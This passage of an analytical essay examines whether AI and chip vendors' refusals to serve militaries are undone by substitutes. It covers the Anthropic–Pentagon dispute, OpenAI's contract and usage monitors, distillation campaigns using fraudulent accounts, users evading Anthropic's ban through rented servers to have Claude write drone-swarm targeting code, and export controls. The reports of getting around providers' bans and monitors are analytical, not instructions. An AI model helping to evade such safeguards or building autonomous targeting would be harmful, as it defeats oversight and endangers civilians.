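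The 90% figure also measures the wrong thing, since nearly all the work that moved was work Anthropic was willing to do. It moved because the government expelled the company, and it would have stayed if the government had accepted the two limits. Nobody has published the two numbers needed to calculate the displacement share for the refused uses: how much mass surveillance and autonomous killing the Pentagon would have done with Claude, and how much it now does with other models.

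Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If Parnell was right, the two sides fought over uses that nobody planned, and there was no such work for another vendor to take over. If he was wrong, a replacement may already be doing the work that was refused. Switching software vendors would look the same in either case, so the switch doesn't show which is true.

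Autonomous weapons may not need these companies' models. In August the New York Times described fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. Software that recognises a vehicle from the air doesn't need to generate text, and it can be small enough to run on the drone. Armies could therefore build many more autonomous weapons even if every developer of large language models kept to Anthropic's limits. This would not be the kind of failure that the displacement argument describes.

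There is almost no evidence on whether the replacements are riskier at the permitted work. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster". But he gave no error rates, and a faster model that misidentifies more buildings would be much worse. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to tools missing from GenAI.mil, so this isn't a comparison of the models.

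The government has not entirely stopped using Anthropic's models, either. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, the company's new model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. The Justice Department also told the California court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Unless the Pentagon forbids this by other means, code written by Claude can still end up in systems from which the Pentagon removed Claude.

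### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

A day after signing, OpenAI published its main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines. Two matched Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system. On the face of it, the Pentagon had hired OpenAI, which claimed to have both of Anthropic's limits, on the same day it expelled Anthropic over them.

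Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright. OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons by itself only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy.

OpenAI has more ways to notice a breach than Anthropic had. Its model runs only in the cloud, where the company operates and can update classifiers that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work alongside the users. Anthropic's limits were "purely contractual", in the California court's words, because the company could not enforce them through software or see what the Pentagon typed. A monitoring program in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools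 had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is a good argument about a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, but a much weaker one about a system in which a model in a data centre picks targets and sends them to a weapon that attacks without human approval. Protection against such a system depends on what the classifiers look for and what OpenAI would do after finding a breach. The company has said that it could terminate the contract. But the government has since told agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of AI on which US forces depend, so by terminating, OpenAI would risk the same treatment as Anthropic.

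OpenAI also claimed that its contract locks in today's laws and policies, so that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not do this, because permission to use a system for "all lawful purposes" ordinarily means lawful at the time of use. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that contracts requiring savings banks to comply with applicable law included laws that Congress passed later. Parties can fix the law as it stood when they signed by adding a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI's published text has none, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government.

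Some of their other cases are weaker evidence. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the free train passes that a railway had promised them for life, because Congress had since banned such passes. The case shows that a stricter law can override a contract. The worry about OpenAI's contract is that the Pentagon will loosen its policy, and nothing in *Mottley* prevents a customer from promising to do less than the law allows. The Pentagon's suppliers had accepted such a promise in Anthropic's usage policy, but OpenAI's sentence on weapons doesn't contain one. Its only dated reference, to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, concerns testing, so it would not preserve any requirement of human control even if a court treated the reference as fixed to that version.

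OpenAI got more from the Pentagon on surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman went back to Michael to rework the wording after critics attacked the first version. The wording OpenAI announced on 2 March prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, and the company said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The Pentagon therefore accepted something close to one of the two limits over which it was punishing Anthropic. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of other work, and the opening reference to "applicable laws" is open to the same argument about changes in the law. Still, this is the best evidence in any of the three cases that a refusal can make the substitute more careful, since few people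 would have been reading OpenAI's contract without the quarrel.

Most of that contract is still secret. The Intercept obtained the amendment of 27 February, under which OpenAI's engineers can work in combat commands, but the government had redacted the whole section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but those companies' agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet handed over, may include one.

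The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document from the same release, a version of the contract under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft and the final contract has no such language. Even a draft is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. There is an innocent reason to want few refusals, since a model that refuses to discuss air strikes is of little use to an air force. But the more refusals a developer trains out of a model, the more it has to rely on the contract and classifiers to prevent misuse.

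### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because it was collecting video faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied some of the image recognition. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract, which was due to expire in 2019. It then published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

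Business Insider reported in 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's part of Project Maven, and Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft also won work on the project. Maven grew from labelling video into the Maven Smart System, the targeting software into which Palantir later built Claude. As in Anthropic's case, the Pentagon had no sudden gap to fill, because Google worked until its contract ran out.

Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its AI leaders argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Five months later, Google signed one of the $200 million contracts. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. No government forced either company to drop its limits. A company can easily adopt or remove a voluntary limit because it needs nobody's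 permission.

Judged by what became of Maven, Google's refusal achieved very little. The project eventually flourished without Google, which shows that substitutes existed. But in 2018 Google had one of the strongest AI research groups in the world, while Palantir was a data-integration company that had to get image recognition from elsewhere. The Pentagon may have lost a year or two of progress, or none. The delay cannot be measured because we cannot observe how Maven would have developed with Google's help.

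### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew some services from a military customer over a use that was already under way. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft ordered a review, which found evidence for parts of the report. On 25 September the company said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

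The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article, weeks before the cut-off, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If they were right, the surveillance archive survived mostly intact, as one would expect, because storage is among the easiest computing services to replace. The AI services might have been harder to replace, but neither the unit nor Microsoft has published what happened to that work. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

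The Microsoft case is better evidence of displacement than the Anthropic dispute. The objectionable use was real, Microsoft stopped some of the services behind it while leaving the rest of the relationship alone, and the data reportedly went elsewhere. However, the evidence for that last, crucial step comes from anonymous sources. The case is also a warning about usage policies in general, because Microsoft had its rule all along but found the breach only after journalists reported it. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it too would have had to hope that outsiders would discover any breach.

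### The price of the next refusal

Google and Microsoft gave up limited pieces of business. Anthropic, by contrast, told the appeals court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The supply-chain-risk designation affected more than the company's own sales to the Pentagon, because it also kept other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on affected work. CCIA, an industry group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widened the range of conduct that can make a firm a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain where they stood. Suppliers considering limits of their own now have to take these risks into account.

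Defenders of the designation say the Pentagon had a real problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer and the California court both accept that a company may refuse to sell to the Pentagon and that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that wants to keep selling to it with conditions.

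Selling with conditions on use is the only form of restriction that could keep a careful supplier working with the military. A company that leaves has no further say in how the military does the work. If the government punishes companies more harshly for setting conditions than for leaving, their sensible choices are to accept every lawful use or stay out of the market. More of the work will then go to suppliers that never set conditions.

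### A law that binds every supplier

Congress could set the limits itself, as Rozenshtein proposed. Thayer's objection would then be much weaker, because any use Congress banned would be unlawful and the vendor would have no private veto.

Such a law would also take effect quickly. Since January the Pentagon has wanted "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. If Howard and Versweyveld are right that such terms follow the law as it changes, a statute would tighten every one of those contracts on the day it came into force, and no company would have to renegotiate. *Mottley* is directly relevant here. This reading contradicts OpenAI's claim about frozen law, but it helps anyone who wants Congress to act.

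The law would need to bind the military as well as its suppliers. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had deliberately signed up open-source developers alongside the makers of proprietary models. A rule about what companies may sell would not cover a model the armed forces had downloaded and adapted.

Existing defence acts mostly require the Pentagon to report information. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to tell the congressional defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither act bans any autonomous weapon. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed stricter limits in the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Any bill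 not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

To write these two limits into law, Congress would need the signature of the president who ordered agencies to drop Anthropic over them, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The precedent for limiting surveillance is also discouraging. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

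The limit on weapons would also be difficult to draft. The same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders, so the law would have to regulate how people use weapons as well as which ones they buy. A requirement of human approval would be simple to write, but an officer could meet it with hardly any judgement, for example by approving a target every twenty seconds on a computer's advice.

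Amodei objected that Claude could not yet do this work reliably. If later models can, a permanent ban might forbid a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaces. Congress could give the ban an expiry date, which would force lawmakers to re-examine the evidence. It could instead let the defence secretary waive the ban, but that would return the decision to the official the law was meant to take it from.

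Enforcement would be hard because much of the relevant conduct is classified. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, and a supplier in that position cannot report violations. OpenAI might be able to report them if its classifiers work as the company describes. Otherwise the job would fall to inspectors inside the Pentagon and to the congressional committees, which would need access to records of actual use and people able to interpret them.

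Courts may be reluctant to intervene in wartime. When the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation, it said it did not want "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. A clear prohibition from Congress would give judges a stronger legal basis for intervening than they had in Anthropic's case, but someone with legal standing would still have to learn of a violation and sue.

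OpenAI has pointed to a milder form of shared governance, a working group that the Pentagon planned to convene with AI developers and cloud companies. The group could be useful for comparing technical safeguards, but it is unlikely to produce limits that the Pentagon opposes, since the Pentagon would be both the group's host and the companies' customer.

Even a strict and well-enforced US statute would not apply abroad. The restriction the US government can impose on foreign armies by itself is to deny them the chips and components they need.

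## What trade and battlefield records show about denying technology to a country

When a government refuses to sell a technology to another country, researchers can check whether that country gets it elsewhere. They can count deliveries from other suppliers, read the tenders in which its army asks companies for bids, and take apart the weapons the army leaves on the battlefield. A tender proves that the army wanted an item, but not that anyone supplied it. Researchers who find a chip in a wrecked drone know that the country obtained it, but possibly before the ban.

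The main weakness of all this evidence is that nobody can observe what the buyer would have had without the control. If an army buys a hundred Chinese drones after the United States refuses to sell it any, it may have switched because of the refusal, or it may have preferred the cheaper drones all along. Wreckage can also mislead. If a control halved an enemy's supply of chips, investigators would still find a chip in every drone they opened, because they can examine only the drones the enemy managed to build.

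### Armed drones and their cameras

For most of the 2010s the United States sold armed drones to very few countries, largely because of a 1987 agreement among supplier states, which China never joined. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles arms transfers from public sources, China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. Some of China's customers had asked the United States first. Jordan, for example, bought Chinese CH-4s after it failed to get American drones.

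Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann studied the spread of armed drones statistically in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022). Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before China began exporting them in 2011. Another 18 countries acquired them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Autocracies also became more likely than democracies to acquire them, which the researchers link to China's entry into the market.

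So substitutes existed, but some Chinese sales did not displace American ones, because the Chinese drones cost a small fraction of the price of an American Reaper and some buyers could never have afforded the Reaper. The Chinese drones were also less reliable. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, and that year a US inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's ten or more CH-4s was fully fit for missions. Counting aircraft therefore overstates how much capability the refused buyers obtained.

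It is hard to say whether Chinese drones did more harm than American ones would have. In January 2020 a missile killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, and a BBC investigation concluded that it came from a Chinese Wing Loong II drone operated by the United Arab Emirates. An American seller might have attached stricter conditions. But Saudi Arabia killed civilians in Yemen with American and British bombs, so Chinese supply might not have been much riskier.

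Canada's embargo on drone cameras is a clearer case because it covered one component and began on a known date. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone used a targeting camera made by Wescam, a company in Ontario. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the camera after reports that Azerbaijan was using it against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. The following April it cancelled 29 export permits after concluding that Turkey had broken its assurances by passing the cameras on. By then Turkey had a replacement. In November 2020 a TB2 fired a missile in a test using a camera from the Turkish firm Aselsan.

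Aselsan's successful camera test a month into the embargo does not show that the embargo was useless, because the company had started work on the camera long before, and one successful test is far from steady production. Turkey also kept pressing Canada to lift the embargo, which Canada did in January 2024 after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO. Turkey would have had less reason to press if its own camera had been as good and as plentiful as the Canadian one, although it also resented an embargo by an ally. The embargo came too late to affect the war that prompted it, because Azerbaijan already had its cameras and the fighting ended in November 2020.

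### When other sellers make a control futile

American export law has its own version of the displacement argument, called foreign availability. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, it exists when a source outside the United States can supply the target country with an item of comparable quality, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. A company can ask the department to investigate, and if the department agrees that the item is available, it should normally remove the control. The president can keep the control on national security grounds, but the government is then supposed to negotiate a shared rule with the other supplier's government to restrict the foreign supply too.

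In 2015, the US Commerce Department found that a type of export-controlled plasma etching machine, which chipmakers use to carve circuits into silicon, was available from a foreign source. A Chinese company was making comparable machines, so the control was mostly costing American manufacturers sales.

The test requires a substitute to be adequate in both quantity and quality, so it is stricter than the usual claim that "someone else will sell it". Chinese armed drones would meet the quantity requirement, but Jordan's and Iraq's experience with them makes their quality doubtful. In November 2020, Aselsan's camera might have been good enough but not available in sufficient quantity.

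The test also assesses supply at only one moment, so it does not account for new suppliers that a control can create. An embargo gives local manufacturers customers who cannot go back to the foreign product. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument against the chip controls in May 2025, when he said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Huang had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but the drawback he described is real and grows with time.

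### Nvidia chips and the Chinese military

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, partly to slow the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army. Nvidia then made slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, and the United States banned those a year later. *The LLM Mirage* recounts that in December 2025 the Trump administration allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a better chip than any of these, in return for a share of the revenue. The rules have changed so often that no one can measure their effect as a single policy.

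In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 organisations, including military units, universities and shell companies. More than 540 of the records name a specific chip model. WireScreen's press release for the study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), presents the findings as proof that the PLA has been acquiring the chips openly for years.

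That claim is stronger than most of the records can support. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, an article in WireScreen's sister publication The Wire China, describes the 540 records as requests, which don't show that anything was delivered. Nearly half were for the A100 or A800. The records also start in 2019, three years before the ban, and the A800 was legal to sell until late 2023, so some of the purchases would not have broken any American rule.

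A Chinese military unit that requests a forbidden Nvidia chip when it could request a Huawei one presumably thinks the Huawei chip is worse or harder to get. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, use PLA procurement documents to argue for tighter limits. This reading of the tenders supports their argument, because export controls would have little effect on a military that was content with Huawei's chips.

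C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that buyers often hide such chips in large orders for many products, so the true number could be much larger.

Developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, so 56 chips are negligible for that purpose. But they would fill seven eight-chip servers, and one or two such servers can run a large open-weight model for a whole department. A control that keeps China from building enormous data centres might therefore do little to stop an intelligence unit from running a model that somebody else has trained.

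American officials also have trouble identifying the PLA's suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 338 organisations that won AI-related contracts from the PLA and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and many also sell to civilian customers. A blacklist of known arms manufacturers would miss most of them. But if the United States tries to deny chips to everyone who might resell them to the PLA, it ends up restricting all of China.

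### Estimates of evasion and delay

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Both figures are uncertain, and Kessler was defending his own department's policy. For comparison, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024. On those numbers, Huawei's output would have been too small to pass the foreign availability test, and smuggling was large but did not come close to replacing open trade.

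Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. In November 2026 the US government moved to stop this. A proposed rule would require licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to prevent Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. Enforcing the limits on China would then mean restricting sales to five more countries.

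A leaky control can still slow a rival. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. This is unusually direct evidence of delay, but it concerns one model from one company.

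Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Chinese developers were already behind in October 2022, so the controls might explain only part of the gap. But the controls might also have caused a delay longer than seven months, if Chinese firms would otherwise have overtaken the Americans. The estimate covers general-purpose models, and a seven-month lag in these may matter little to an army that takes three years to adopt new software.

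### Copying models through their answers

A developer short of chips can save computing power by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This is common and legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. The o1 model did the computation-heavy reasoning once, on American chips, and the Chinese team could reuse the results.

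In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of secretly carrying out distillation on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it makes development times "significantly shorter", but they don't say by how many months. China dismissed the accusation, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported.

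Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, while OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then their dates for the copying are wrong. The copying may still have happened, but the advisory is a poor guide to how much it contributed to DeepSeek's early success.

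Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic has reasons to stress the problem, because it has campaigned for chip controls and competes with Alibaba, but it is the only party that can see the traffic.

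People disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in April that the distilled models' abilities might not last as American firms got better at detecting the practice. The Shanghai researchers worried that developers who relied on distillation would stay dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

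Copying complicates the displacement argument in two ways. A company that refuses Chinese customers can end up helping to train the substitute they use. That substitute may also be riskier than the original because, as Anthropic points out, a copied model does not inherit the safeguards that stop Claude from helping dangerous users. If so, the relative risk is above 1 for at least some uses.

Some customers who seemed to be using a substitute were still using the restricted model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One of the users, probably affiliated with the PLA, was analysing surveillance video of a single person. DeepSeek did something similar, and the requests it relayed included some from an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's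 defence ministry. Anyone who counted these people as users of Chinese models would have overestimated the share of use that had moved to substitutes, because Claude was still answering their requests without Anthropic's knowledge.

### Open-weight models in military hands

Armies can often download an open-weight model instead of copying the technology. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open-weight model Llama, even though Meta's terms prohibited military use. Chinese military buyers have since issued many tenders for systems that use DeepSeek's open-weight models.

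Russia depends on such models even more. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia has not tried to compete in training the largest models. Its developers instead adapt Llama, the French company Mistral's models, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. They can do this with little computing power of their own, and export controls cannot take back a model they have already downloaded. The companies that make these models can still decide not to publish the parameters of future ones.

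### Nvidia computers in Russian drones

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that the drone chose its final target by itself. The drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found cameras in the wreckage of such drones but no antennas for an operator to steer them. They also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is widely used in robots.

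The computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its contents. They found terrain images the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator sends the drone towards a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone picks a target, such as a propane tank, when it gets close.

This evidence is good but has some gaps. The investigators were Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage the newspaper photographed came from two drones other than the one that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) presents the three deaths as the first of their kind on record, but CSIS had already written in April that Russia was still developing another apparently autonomous drone, the V2U,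 despite civilian casualties.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but that it is available through resellers. CSIS examined a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 foreign components recovered from Russian weapons and identified 705 that were found in drones and could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors.

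Chinese companies made less than 9% of the parts, yet CSIS calls China the main channel for getting the parts to Russia. The Chinese share is low because the database identifies a part by where its maker is headquartered, and China mostly resells Western products. A ban on American sellers would therefore do little to stop many of these parts unless it also covered resellers in China and Hong Kong.

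The count has limits that CSIS partly acknowledges. It includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so many of the 465 may have been doing something much simpler. It also doesn't show how many drones Russia would have built if it could buy the parts freely. Prices are better evidence of an effect than wreckage because Russia can be compared with other buyers. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies compared what China charged Russia for export-controlled goods with what it charged other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by almost 90% for Russia and by about 9% for everyone else. However, the war also made Russia more desperate to buy, which may explain some of the difference.

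One of Anthropic's cases shows where such a markup comes from. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to work out how to buy German magnetometers through a Chinese distributor. The manager also had it break down the cost of an existing route through a Hong Kong intermediary, a Chinese trading firm and an unauthorised Russian distributor, each of which took a cut. Such a markup could matter a good deal for a machine tool, but if smuggling doubles the price of a $300 computer, it adds only $300 to the price of a drone.

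Anthropic also caught people in Russia trying to build software for a drone swarm. They were probably freelancers, and they used commercial virtual private servers to get around the company's ban on Russian users. Starting in mid-May 2026, they used Claude to write code that would let the drones share information, find enemy drone operators and steer into a target. They trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, and its target categories included "person". They planned to give each drone a small language model that could order an attack without human approval. They loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that they flew a swarm.

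Anthropic closed the accounts, but the users already had the code Claude had written in their own files, and nobody knows what they did next. In a separate case, missile developers in northern Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude by the time Anthropic banned them. Refusing service seems more useful early in such a project than late, but in both cases Anthropic found out only after the work was well under way.

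### Whether chips are the right thing to control

The Jetson Orin is central to the argument of *The LLM Mirage*, which Gupta and Reddie published in January 2026. American policy has treated the computing power behind a model as a measure of its danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations used in training. But Ukraine's army runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Jetson computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Gupta and Reddie also cite a Chinese dataset for teaching a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers. A threshold aimed at the largest models would miss both Ukraine's models and the Chinese dataset, despite their plain military uses, and would cover many large models that nobody intends to use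 as weapons.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that a control is easy to bargain away if it doesn't define the harm it should prevent. When the government withdrew a worldwide set of chip rules in 2025 and later let Nvidia sell the H200, the debate was about industry and diplomacy. Nobody had to show that the chips had become less dangerous, because nobody had specified the danger. They would define weaponisation by an actor's intent or a system's demonstrated ability to cause harm, and update the thresholds using tests that cover data and algorithms as well as computing power.

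Critics of chip controls are responding to a case made by Ben Buchanan, who later advised Biden on AI. AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can be emailed across a border, but computing power requires physical chips. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and customs officers can count the chips and stop them from leaving the country. On this view, computing power could be the best place to intervene even if it is a poor measure of danger.

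Gupta and Reddie's alternative has practical problems. Testing a model's abilities requires access to it, which a rival army will not give, and by the time there is a model to test, the chips have already been used to train it. Their definition also covers any system that can "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which might include good logistics software. They cite DeepSeek's R1 as a leading model trained on chips that complied with the controls. But those chips were H800s, which the United States later banned, so R1 could also be evidence that the first threshold was too lenient.

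Still, they are clearly right about weapons like the one in Zaporizhzhia. A government cannot keep a cheap computer for hobbyists and robot makers out of an enemy's hands for long, and trying would badly damage ordinary trade. Chip controls have a better chance of slowing work that needs tens of thousands of chips, such as training the strongest models or running them for a whole army. Even there, the United States cannot act alone, because Taiwan makes most advanced chips and the Netherlands and Japan make machines essential for producing them. Large stocks of chips are also hard to hide, so some arms control proposals would use them to check what a rival is doing.

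## Whether rivals can check each other's military AI

A treaty reduces harm only if its members comply, and a government that cannot tell whether its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat. Checking compliance is hard for military AI because states do not want to show each other their weapons, and even a state willing to show everything might be unable to prove what its software will do.

### Why inspection can defeat itself

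Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. The usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state with nothing to hide could simply let inspectors in. But an inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough that they would probably catch a cheat, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learned than keep the agreement.

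Sometimes no level of inspection can both deter cheating and keep the inspected country safe from attack. Suppose a country has ten drone bases and could hide forbidden weapons at one of them. The country gains 3 if it cheats successfully and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. If they visit six bases at random, the expected gain (0.4 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 2), so they must visit at least seven to deter cheating. But each visit also helps the rival plan an attack. If a surprise attack becomes worthwhile once the rival has seen five bases, the country cannot safely allow more than four visits.

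Negotiators argued over similar numbers in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist.

If visits gave the rival no military advantage, inspectors could go to all ten bases. Coe and Vaynman prove that an agreement would then be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. Their proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain. This assumption is reasonable for missiles, because inspectors could in principle watch every building, but it may be false for software.

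Inspectors have to see enough to tell whether a state is complying, without exposing its other secrets. This is hardest when the weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look more closely, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow him. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem, but both sides would have to trust that inspector, and the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN teams in Iraq.

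### Where AI falls

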